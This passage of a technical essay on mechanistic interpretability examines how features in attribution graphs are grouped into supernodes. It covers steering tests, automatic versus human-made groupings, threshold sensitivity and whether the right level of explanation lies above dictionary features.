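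The experiment that comes closest to testing this looked at swaps to Facebook from six other products. All 67 features for Facebook, amplified together, could produce "Mark Zuckerberg". Birardi and Paulo then amplified only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential of them, at strengths of 20, 50, 100 and 200. None of these smaller sets ever succeeded. If all 67 features were interchangeable and equally active, ten of them at a strength of about 134 would give the same total as the whole set at 20:

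67 × 20 = 1,340 = 10 × 134

The tested strengths of 100 and 200 lie on either side of this value, but both failed. This suggests that the other 57 features contribute something the top ten lack.

However, the 67 features come from several supernodes, so the smaller sets may have left out whole supernodes, not just members of one. The features also weren't equally active, and the more influential ones tended to be less active, so the totals may not match. A strength of 100 or 200 is also far beyond anything seen on normal text. The researchers tried strengths of 50 to 200 on 80 other swaps that had narrowly failed, and none succeeded.

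Even the default strength of 20 can be too high. At that strength, the model often began its output with the code fragment "AddTagHelper" in swaps to Oklahoma, but 37 of 42 such swaps worked at a strength of 5. A swap that fails at high strength may therefore have failed because the intervention was too strong, rather than because the features in the group have different roles.

### Keeping the total fixed

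A direct test would move activity from one member of a group to another while keeping the group's total activity the same. The human-annotated "Texas" group in Gemma-2-2B would be a good place to start because it has only six nodes.

The researcher would first hold every member at its recorded activity, since otherwise raising an early feature could also change the later ones. They would then make two changes separately. In the first, they move a fixed amount of activity from one member to another, so the total stays the same. In the second, they lower the total by that amount and keep the proportions the same. If L is the log-odds of "Austin", the useful comparison is

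r = |L(shifted) − L(original)| / |L(scaled) − L(original)|

When r is near zero, the group's total activity matters, but how it is split among the features hardly does. An r near one means that moving activity between features in the group matters as much as changing the total.

For example, suppose two features each start with an activity of 4. The table shows invented results for two possible groups:

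| Activities | Total | Log-odds, group A | Log-odds, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 (original) | 8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3, 3 (scaled) | 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6, 2 (shifted) | 8 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

The two groups respond identically to scaling, but r is 0.1 for group A and 0.9 for group B. Treating group A as one variable loses little, while describing group B requires at least a second number for the balance.

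If some features have stronger effects than others, the researcher should use a weighted total of their activations. But any group can pass the test if the researcher fits the weights to a single output, so the researcher should choose the weights using one output and test them on another, such as the answer to a prompt that asks for the largest city in Texas. The activations should also stay within the range that the features reach on ordinary text.

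Running the same test between supernodes would help, for example by moving activity from a "Texas" feature to a "capital" feature. This should change the output more than moving activity between two "Texas" features does. If it doesn't, the boundary between the supernodes may not mark a real difference in what the features do.

A simpler version could reuse the swap from Texas to California. The researcher would activate a random half of the California features instead of all of them, raise their strength to keep the weighted total the same, and repeat this with many different halves. If nearly every half produces "Sacramento", the features are probably close to interchangeable for this purpose. If only some halves do, comparing them should show which features the swap depends on.

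## How much does the explanation depend on the grouping choices?

A steering experiment tests a grouping that someone has already chosen. Another person or program could group the same features differently, and the experiment would then test a different claim. Some of these differences are cosmetic, but others change how the model seems to reach its answer.

### Two versions of the Dallas graph

Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic version of the Dallas graph with the one that people had annotated by hand. (The prompts differ slightly, because the human version starts with "Fact:".)

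| | Human version | Automatic version |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 21 | 458 |
| Groups | capital; state; Texas; preposition followed by place name; capital cities / say a capital city | capital; state; Texas; Dallas; Austin; Say (capital); Say (Texas); Say (Austin) |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The automatic version gets higher scores mainly because it includes more features, and omitted nodes count as errors. Suppose that the output gets 50% of its input from a "Texas" feature, 30% from a "capital" feature and 20% from an error node, and that both features get all their input from the prompt. If a researcher selects only the "Texas" feature, the replacement score is 0.5 and the completeness score is

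(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Adding the "capital" feature raises them to 0.8 and 0.89. An extra feature can never lower the replacement score, because it can only add routes from the prompt to the output. It usually raises completeness too, unless the new feature gets most of its input from errors or omitted nodes.

In the real graphs, using 22 times as many features raises the completeness score by only 0.13, so the human annotators had already picked many of the important ones. The replacement score rises more, by 0.23, probably because one missing feature breaks every path that runs through it.

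The two versions also differ in their groups, which neither score takes into account. Only the automatic version has a "Say (Texas)" group, which suggests that "Texas" competes with "Austin" as an answer. This is plausible, because Arora and colleagues found that a different model answers "Texas" when they switch off a group of neurons that promote capitals. The human version has a group for prepositions before place names, which the automatic version lacks. The two sets of features are about equally good at changing another state's capital to "Austin", so that experiment doesn't show which account is more accurate.

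### Paired graphs that tell different stories

Patel and colleagues show two versions of eight graphs side by side, one with groups made by people and one with groups their pipeline made from the 100 most influential features. The two versions often agree on the main step. In the graph about Michael Jordan's sport, both have a basketball group. In the graph where the model completes "Mexico:peso :: US:" with "dollar", both have groups for currency and for the US.

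For the French prompt about Jordan, however, the pipeline also made a group called "Say football". A reader of that version would expect suppressing the football features to make the model name basketball more confidently. The human version gives no reason to expect this. For the Spanish prompt, the pipeline grouped features for Spanish text separately, so the diagram shows the language and the sport as separate influences on the answer.

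The test set also has a French and a Spanish prompt that both ask for the season after spring. The pipeline made a "say summer" group for each. The human annotators made a summer group for one prompt, but only a general group for seasons and times of year for the other. The model could have a specific step for summer in one language but not the other, since the two graphs needn't contain the same features, or the annotators may just have made different choices.

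The two labels also lead to different predictions. If the features represent summer, amplifying them should make only the word for summer more likely. If they represent seasons in general, the words for winter and autumn should become more likely too. Patel and colleagues steered only their groups for states and countries, so it's unclear which label is right.

### Choices that become settings

In ADAG, the user chooses the number of groups. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues switched off 25 of their 64 groups, one at a time. This lowered the probability of "Austin" by more than three percentage points for only three groups, so most of these groups add little to the explanation of this answer.

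More groups don't guarantee more detail where it matters. ADAG merged Dallas and Texas even with 64 groups, although people had kept them apart with only eight. With 16 groups, Texas would probably have to share a group with other states, because the questions cover more than 16 states.

Some of the inconsistencies in ADAG's names matter more than others. Calling group 2 "capital city first token" or "capital cities" makes little difference. But group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in one table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other. The first name suggests that the neurons suppress correct answers in general, while the second suggests that they suppress the answer for one state.

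Patel and colleagues' pipeline lets researchers choose how many features to group and whether to run the final review. The review removes 16% to 25% of the groups, depending on the number of features, but changes the feature detection score by at most 1.3 points. Researchers therefore can't use that score to decide whether the removed groups were worth keeping.

### Rules that favour the expected story

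The pipeline's written instructions affect the explanation more directly. Under these instructions, the annotating model should produce a cohesive graph that highlights the main meaning of the prompt. Each group should connect to at least one other group and not be "an isolated curiosity". The model should drop any group that has no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the predicted answer. It should usually merge two groups of the same kind if they cover the same part of the explanation.

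These are sensible rules for making a readable diagram, but they can also make a graph match the explanation a researcher already has in mind. Suppose the model partly gets "Austin" from a feature for cities with large universities. The feature's description mentions neither states nor capitals, so the annotating model might well leave it out. The diagram would then show only Dallas, Texas and Austin. It would look cleaner, and a researcher who expected those two steps would have no sign that another feature contributed.

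The annotating model selects relevant features based on their descriptions, not their measured effects. On the 15 graphs with human annotations, it left out almost half of the 50 most influential features. Many of these may well be general features that don't help explain the answer, but their descriptions alone aren't enough to show that.

The rule against grammatical groups could remove part of the mechanism even in the Dallas graph. The instructions rule out groups of containment verbs. But in "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the word "containing" relates the city to the state, and probe prompting has a role for features for words like this, with names such as "(containing) related". If these features help the model get from Dallas to Texas, Patel and colleagues' diagram probably won't show their contribution.

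The same rule is unclear for the three test prompts where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". One instruction makes an exception for prompts about grammar, but another bans grammatical groups "under any circumstances".

The annotating model is also instructed to keep groups for answers that compete with the predicted one, which may be why it kept "Say football". It is instructed to prefer specific names to general ones too, which may be why it wrote "say summer" where people wrote about seasons. So these differences between the human and automatic graphs may come from the instructions as much as from the features.

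The relevance rule is a particular problem when researchers search many graphs for unexpected mechanisms, as Patel and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages. The pipeline may discard the unexpected features before the search begins.

Human annotators have similar preferences but rarely write them down. When the rules are written, a researcher can at least remove one and rerun the pipeline. Patel and colleagues' code includes alternative instructions on how specific the groups should be, but they report results for only one version. It would also help to publish a list of the most influential features that the pipeline left out, with the reason for each.

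### Stable thresholds

Probe prompting uses numerical thresholds to give each feature one of four roles. Birardi and Paulo report a test of the sensitivity to these thresholds in an appendix, although they describe it as unmeasured in their list of limitations. They pooled about 8,000 features from their four domains and moved each of the four main thresholds by 10%. Each change altered the roles of between 0.05% and 1.5% of the features. Even among features close to a threshold, fewer than 4% changed roles.

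The researchers then set the rules aside and looked for natural clusters in the six measurements that the rules use. Three methods gave three different numbers:

| Method | What it looks for | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Ward clustering with silhouette scores | Features that are closer to their own cluster than to the next | 8 |
| Gaussian mixture with an information criterion (BIC) | The best fit from bell-shaped clusters, with a penalty for each extra one | 10 |
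| HDBSCAN | Dense regions, leaving out scattered features | 13 |

None of them chose four. The dictionary role, for features that detect one word, fell into two separate regions. Birardi and Paulo suspect this is because an exception in the rules also assigns some early-layer features to that role.

The four roles still partly resemble the clusters. The adjusted Rand index is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. It was 0.51 between the roles and a four-cluster solution, and 0.62 between the roles and a solution with about ten clusters. Within single domains, the four-cluster figure ranged from 0.24 for paintings to 0.60 for products. Birardi and Paulo describe the roles as a deliberately coarse version of a finer structure.

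The thresholds can be stable even if four is the wrong number of roles. Suppose the values of some measurement are bunched around 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.45 or 0.55 wouldn't reassign any features, but the threshold would still put four bunches into two groups. Stability shows that few features lie near the threshold, but features on the same side of it may still belong in different groups.

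The higher counts don't show that a finer grouping is better, either. The clustering used measurements such as how often a feature peaks on the same word, and ignored the feature's effect on the output. Two clusters might affect the answer in the same way, in which case a researcher could merge them under conditional irrelevance. A single cluster might also mix features that promote "Austin" with features that suppress it. Choosing between four roles and ten would require steering the features.

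### The same feature in different graphs

Birardi and Paulo also checked whether a feature that appears in the graphs for two prompts gets the same group in both.

| Domain | Unrelated group | Corresponding group | Same group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 7.3% | 16.2% | 76.6% |
| Products | 18.4% | 16.5% | 65.2% |
| Paintings | 19.1% | 9.9% | 71.0% |
| Books | 39.7% | 12.8% | 47.5% |

A feature moves to a corresponding group if, for example, it is in "Say (Austin)" for Dallas and "Say (Sacramento)" for Oakland. The high share of unrelated groups for books may be partly an error, because the matching program handles literary names poorly.

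Birardi and Paulo consider it appropriate for features to move to a corresponding group, but some of these moves cast doubt on the labels. Four features were in the "Texas" group for the Dallas prompt and in the "California" group for the Oakland prompt. These features presumably don't represent Texas in particular, so "Texas" is too specific a label for them, even though the program followed its rules.

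### Would two people agree?

No published study seems to have asked several people to group the same attribution graph independently. The claim that people group features inconsistently therefore rests on researchers' experience, not measurement. Patel and colleagues compared one human grouping of each graph with their pipeline's groupings. They used only one language model as the annotator and don't report how much its groups vary from run to run.

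A study of this kind would need more than a single agreement score. Take the six "Texas" nodes and five "capital" nodes from the human version of the Dallas graph, which form 55 pairs. Suppose that three people group them as follows:

- Ana makes two groups, "Texas" and "capital".
- Ben does the same but splits "Texas" into three early nodes and three late ones.
- Cleo makes two groups like Ana but moves one "Texas" node into "capital".

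Ana and Ben disagree about whether the two nodes belong together in 9 of the pairs, and Ana and Cleo disagree in 10, so their agreement is about 84% and 82% respectively. But merging two boxes in Ben's diagram turns it into Ana's, while Cleo's diagram implies a different role for one of the features.

### Is there only one correct explanation?

Even if every annotator agreed, a different explanation might fit the model equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. They could interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gives 45,543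 explanations in total.

They also started from possible algorithms and looked for them in the network. For example, a network could compute XOR as "either input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They tried two algorithms and found that both fitted the same network. Altogether, there were 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons so that every intervention had the predicted effect. So even if an explanation passes all the steering tests, a rival explanation may pass them too.

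As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. Language models are much larger than these networks but also do far more tasks, so it's hard to predict how serious the problem is for them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over.

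An attribution graph leaves the researcher less freedom than this, because the dictionary determines the features and a calculation determines the edges. But the researcher regains some freedom in choosing how to group and name the features.

Not every pair of different explanations is in conflict. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but describe different computations. By this standard, Ana's and Ben's diagrams are compatible, because they describe the same features at different levels of detail. One diagram in which Dallas leads to Austin through Texas and another in which it leads there directly are incompatible if each is a complete account. (In this case the model seems to use both routes, so a complete diagram would need to show both.)

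Someone who only wants to predict or control a model may not mind having several explanations, as long as they all work. Having several matters more to someone who wants to know which computation the model performs.

### Which differences matter?

Explanations of real language models also vary with the method. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested methods for finding circuits, the parts of a model responsible for a task, on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They resampled the data 100 times, reworded prompts and changed the methods' settings. Small changes often produced very different circuits, so they argue that a circuit depends on the pipeline as well as the model, and that researchers should routinely report how stable their results are. *Certified Circuits* (2026) looks for guarantees that a circuit will stay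 the same under limited changes to the data. These circuits summarise many prompts, whereas an attribution graph explains one output, so grouping may not be equally unstable.

Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds. The first occurs when a new sample of similar prompts produces a different circuit, and a better method can remove much of it. The second occurs when rewording the prompts changes the circuit, because the model tends to use different circuits for different wordings. The third occurs when a circuit that works well on average scores very poorly on some individual prompts. Wu and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because it often comes from how the score is defined.

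For supernodes, a practical test is whether a change in the grouping alters the predicted result of an experiment.

| Difference between two groupings | Does a prediction change? |
|---|---|
| "capital cities" or "capital city first token" | Hardly |
| "Texas" as one group or split by layer | Only if the early and late features have different effects |
| With or without features for the general topic | Probably not for which capital the model names |
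| "say summer" or "seasons" | Yes: amplifying the group should favour either summer or every season |
| With or without "Say football" | Yes: suppressing the football features should favour basketball |
| "Dallas" and "Texas" together or apart | Yes: only separate groups predict what happens if Texas changes and Dallas doesn't |

A researcher could compare two or three reasonable groupings of the same graph and report which claims hold in all of them. Both versions of the Dallas graph in Gemma-2-2B have a "Texas" group, so the "Texas" step doesn't depend on who did the grouping. Only one has a "Say (Texas)" group, so the claim that "Texas" competes with "Austin" needs a separate experiment.

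## Does grouping show that the right level of explanation lies above the features?

Researchers who want to explain a language model's output nearly always end up talking about supernodes, although the dictionary gives them individual features. That might be a sign that the features are too fine, and that the real causes are things like "Texas" and "say a capital". The argument would go like this:

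1. Readable explanations of a model's output use supernodes.
2. The differences between the members of a supernode don't matter to the output.
3. A proportionate explanation leaves out differences that don't matter to the effect.
4. So the proportionate level of explanation lies above the features in the dictionary.

This argument is a reconstruction. No published work seems to defend it in exactly this form, and the assessment below is original except where it cites a source.

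Choosing between features and supernodes means choosing how finely to describe the model's algorithm, which is a different sense of "level" from the neuroscientist David Marr's. Marr distinguished what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry the algorithm out. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) places circuit analysis, including the manual grouping of features into supernodes, at the algorithmic level, so moving from features to supernodes stays within that level.

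### A network where the argument works

The best version of the argument concerns one group and one effect, and it doesn't rely on supernodes being easier to read. If nothing about the individual members could still change the effect once the group has a particular value, then listing the members is like saying that Sophie pecked because the target was scarlet, when she would have pecked at any shade of red.

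Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small hand-built network that passes this test. The network looks at two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs match or both pairs don't. If the objects in the first pair have the codes x₁ and x₂, two hidden units compare them:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Both units are zero when the objects match. When they don't, one unit is active, and which one depends on the order of the objects. But every unit in the next layer gives h₁ and h₂ the same weight, so only their sum has any effect. If the codes are 0 and 1, the sum is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch in either order.

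For this network, "the first pair doesn't match" explains the output better than "h₂ was active". The network's weights make this true, whether or not anyone reads the explanation. So the argument can succeed, at least for one group and one effect. Whether it also succeeds for language models depends on whether the premises are true of their supernodes.

### Are the premises true?

The readable explanations in published diagrams mostly use supernodes, but merging features is only part of why these diagrams succeed. They are short partly because researchers leave out most of the features, and some of the remaining features stand alone, as three do in the human-annotated Dallas graph.

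The weakest premise is that differences between a supernode's members don't matter, and nobody has checked it for most published supernodes. Researchers have nearly always steered whole groups, which can't show that the members are interchangeable. The linear test for supernodes also suggests that groups spanning many layers will often fail.

Philosophers disagree about the premise on proportionality. Yablo's original principle supports it, but Woodward's revised one counts a complete detailed explanation as equally good if someone can state it, and someone can state a list of a few hundred features, however tedious. On Woodward's view, it would follow at most that an explanation may, but need not, leave out the individual features.

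### Do supernodes serve the reader or fit the effect?

One reply is that the argument confuses readability with proportionality, which depends on what the effect is sensitive to. Readers can keep only a handful of boxes in mind, so they would need to group hundreds of nodes even if each one influenced the output differently. The need to group therefore isn't evidence that the differences between the nodes are irrelevant.

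Patel and colleagues' instructions to their annotating model contain both standards. The model should merge two groups if separating them wouldn't change how a reader understands the reasoning, but it should preserve any distinction that explains why the original model chose one output over another. The annotating model isn't given the graph's edges or any steering results, so it can reasonably guess what helps a reader but can't measure which distinctions affect the output.

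The two standards may be more closely related than this reply suggests. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) measures how good an explanation is by how much it helps a listener make decisions, and derives proportionality from that. In its version of the pigeon example, Bob sees the bird peck at a scarlet target and wants to buy targets for a demonstration. He doesn't know which other colours would work, but Alice knows that any shade of red would. If she says that the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, Bob may infer that only scarlet works, since otherwise she would have said "red", and buy too narrow a range. "Red" is the better explanation because it leads him to buy the right targets.

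A diagram with six separate "Texas" boxes could mislead a reader in the same way, by suggesting that each box does a different job. So an explanation can be too detailed even for a reader with plenty of time and a perfect memory.

But what helps Bob also depends on the pigeon. If it pecked only at scarlet, the explanation "red" would be just as easy to understand, but Bob would waste money on crimson targets. His goals determine which question to answer, but not which answer is correct. Similarly, a reader may only want to know why the model chose Austin, but whether one "Texas" box is enough to explain that depends on the model.

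An explanation also depends on which words are available. According to the same account, English has no single word for "scarlet or blue". If a pigeon pecked at exactly those two colours, Alice might just say "scarlet" to save effort, so Bob couldn't safely infer that the pigeon doesn't peck at blue. Supernodes have names of a few words, so annotators are probably more likely to form a group with a familiar name, such as "Texas", than one without, such as "sums that end in 5 because the inputs end in 6 and 9". Some groups may be missing from diagrams only because they are hard to name.

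This reply succeeds against anyone who argues from readability alone. Readability is still relevant, because a short description that predicts the results of new experiments must capture some regularity in the model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes the related point that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities in the data. A diagram with five boxes is evidence for a coarser level if it predicts the results of interventions about as well as the full graph does, but not if it is merely shorter.

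### Is the dictionary at fault?

Another reply is that the features are too fine, but only because the dictionary is flawed. If training the dictionary split the network's single "Texas" feature into six, a better dictionary would contain just one, and researchers wouldn't need a level of explanation above the features.

There are good reasons for this view. Shi and colleagues treat dictionary features as estimates of the network's own features, which are usually unknown. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right units. And when researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found no feature active on all twelve.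 Each "say during" feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries had narrower features.

It's often hard to tell whether the model itself uses several related features or the dictionary has split one feature into several. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the "-ent" rhyme itself. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces. Merging the features would recover the original rule if the transcoder split it, but would hide how the model finds the rhyme if it combines several rules.

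The reply also assumes that a correct dictionary exists. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question this assumption, which they call the "One True Decomposition". They point out that researchers see feature splitting as a problem largely because they expect the network to have one set of true features. Without that expectation, a dictionary with one "Texas" feature and another with six might both be acceptable descriptions at different levels of detail.

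According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers use the word "feature" for neurons, directions in a model's activity, elements of a dictionary and nodes of a circuit, which "reflects genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". A conclusion about what lies above one dictionary's features is therefore weak evidence about features in the other senses.

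So far, changing the units hasn't removed the need to group. Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 raw neurons that helps a model choose a verb to agree with its subject. Several neurons in the middle layers carried the same information about whether the noun was singular or plural. Nested dictionaries may do better because they contain both general and specific features, so a researcher could choose a coarser level of detail within the same dictionary. The general features can be the more useful ones. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026), predictions of activity in the brain's language network drew mainly on the general features, the first 128 in the dictionary.

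The strongest evidence for the reply comes from a trained version of the network that compares pairs. As Geiger and colleagues recount, researchers looked for groups of hidden units that acted as "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and couldn't find any. They succeeded only after rotating the space of activity, which replaces each unit with a weighted combination of several. Grouping the original units could not have revealed the algorithm, because each unit carried parts of both variables.

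Researchers train dictionaries to find such units, and when a dictionary fails to find them, grouping its features into supernodes may not fix the problem. So the need to group shows at most that a particular dictionary is too fine for a particular question.

If researchers can redefine the units at will, a description can pass every causal test without being the right one. This follows from a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025), which Geiger and colleagues discuss. The theorem covers networks that solve a task, are large enough and lose almost no information between layers. If the new units can be arbitrarily complicated, every such network implements every algorithm for the task. However, the required units are so contrived that Sutter's team couldn't get a computer to learn them, even though they knew the units existed.

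Geiger and colleagues are willing to call all of these descriptions true. They think the good ones are those that also help people predict what the system will do in new cases, which will probably require units close to the ones the system uses.

### Different prompts, different groups

Researchers make supernodes for one prompt at a time, and a question about Louisiana may need different groups from one about Dallas. If the right level of detail changes with the question, there may be no single right level of explanation above the features.

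A model may not always represent a concept with the same features, even if the concept is simple. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, asks researchers to identify which features of a model represent a concept, such as carrying the one in addition. It tests the answer by copying those features' values from the model's run on one sum into its run on another and checking whether the output changes as it should. The paper predicts that the match between concepts and features "will not be static, even in the simplest cases".

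Several authors take a similar view of levels in general. Williams and colleagues compare neural networks to living things, which biologists study at levels from molecules to ecosystems. A neuron's firing can be a single step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself by ion channels. They argue that no one level is the only mechanistic one and that lower levels aren't more real. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that different purposes need different and sometimes overlapping models. Lindsey and colleagues also expect interpretability to need a "patchwork" of models at several levels, as biology does. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers state what an explanation is for.

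This reply defeats the conclusion as stated, because "the proportionate level" implies that there is only one. The reply is compatible with a weaker conclusion, that for each question some grouping fits better than the individual features, even if no grouping fits every question. Allowing different groupings for different questions doesn't make the choice arbitrary, because once a researcher has settled on a question, the model determines whether the differences between two "Texas" features affect the answer.

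There is also a reason to prefer groups that work on many prompts. Geiger and colleagues say that a causally accurate account would seem to be enough if we only wanted to explain one precisely defined behaviour. But people almost always also want to know what the system will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also succeed with arrows that point up or down. If the child fails, "same" was the wrong label for what the child was detecting. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of prediction works for language models too. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that locating such variables inside a model helps predict its behaviour on variants of a task, such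 as the same price comparison in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

An attribution graph explains one output, so a "Texas" group can work well for the Dallas prompt and be useless for predicting anything else. If the same features also represented Texas on prompts about Houston and El Paso, and changing them had the expected effect each time, that would be stronger evidence that the group is a real variable of the model. Grouping features separately for each graph can't provide this evidence.

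### When merging goes too far

Merging features can hide a mechanism. The clearest case is addition, where Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one route for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it answered 91. Both answers have the right tens digit and the wrong last digit, as expected if only the last-digit route was disrupted. A graph that merged both routes into a single "sum" supernode would give no reason to expect this pattern.

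Some labels in the addition graphs of Patel and colleagues were too specific, naming individual digits of the prompt, while others were too vague, such as "numeric context". Making every label more general would have fixed the specific ones but made the vague ones worse.

Merging features from different layers has a similar drawback. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds that the field's explanations should give a causal chain without unexplained gaps. The "Texas" box in the Dallas graph hides a long stretch of that chain, though this may not matter to someone who only wants to know which state the model identified.

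A defender of the argument can correctly answer that none of these merges meets its conditions. The rough size and the last digit affect the answer differently, so the premise that the differences don't matter is false for a "sum" box, and the argument doesn't support making one. But this makes the argument much less useful as a guide to practice, because it justifies merging only features that have already passed a test, not preferring supernodes in general. Arora and colleagues build a small part of such a test into ADAG by keeping nodes with opposing effects apart.

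### Austin rather than what?

Most of the disagreement about the right level of detail goes away once the effect to be explained is specific enough. "Why did the model say Austin?" could mean "Why Austin rather than Sacramento?" The "Texas" group may then be enough to answer it, since replacing Texas features with California ones made Claude 3.5 Haiku say "Sacramento". The question could also mean "Why Austin rather than Texas?", and then the answer is in the groups for capitals. An attribution graph doesn't settle which of these the reader has in mind. Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open problem, since a graph accounts for the answer the model gave but not for what stopped it from giving another.

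The contrast can change the right level of detail, as an invented example shows. Suppose a "Texas" group has two features with activities a₁ and a₂. The first has a weight of 3 to "say Austin" and 1 to "say Houston", and the second has a weight of 1 to "say Austin" and 3 to "say Houston". Both have a weight of −1 to "say Sacramento". The correct answer to two prompts about Texas is "Austin", but the model gives it for only one of them.

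| Prompt | a₁ | a₂ | Total | Input to "say Austin" | Input to "say Houston" | Input to "say Sacramento" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Fails | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 | −4 |

Subtracting the inputs gives Austin's lead over each rival:

lead over Sacramento = 4a₁ + 2a₂  
lead over Houston = 2a₁ − 2a₂

The lead over Sacramento is positive whenever either feature is active, so saying that the "Texas" group was on is enough to explain why the model output "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". The lead over Houston, however, depends only on the difference between the two features' activations. The group's total is 4 on both prompts, so a researcher who looked only at the total couldn't explain the failure.

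The swap from Vermont to Kansas that made Gemma-2-2B write "Hutchinson" may be a real case of this kind. The group seems to have carried the right state, but that wasn't enough to produce the right city. Finding out why would require looking at the group's members.

However, explaining the failure doesn't necessarily require returning to single features, because the difference a₁ − a₂ combines both features just as the total does. Replacing a₁ and a₂ with their sum and difference is the sort of rotation needed for the trained pair-comparing network, apart from scale and sign. So the "Texas" box can stay, as long as it holds both the sum and the difference.

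The coarse description can still help explain a failure. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the simple pair-comparing algorithm almost perfectly but treats one mismatched pair as a match. A more complicated algorithm that included this exception would describe the network exactly, but then the network would be following its algorithm correctly even when it got the answer wrong. With the simple algorithm, we can say that the network misrepresented the pair, which may better explain the wrong answer.

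The same applies to the failed Texas prompt. The activities of the two features account for the answer "Houston" exactly, but they don't show what the model got right. We need the "Texas" group to say that the model found the right state but chose the wrong city in it.
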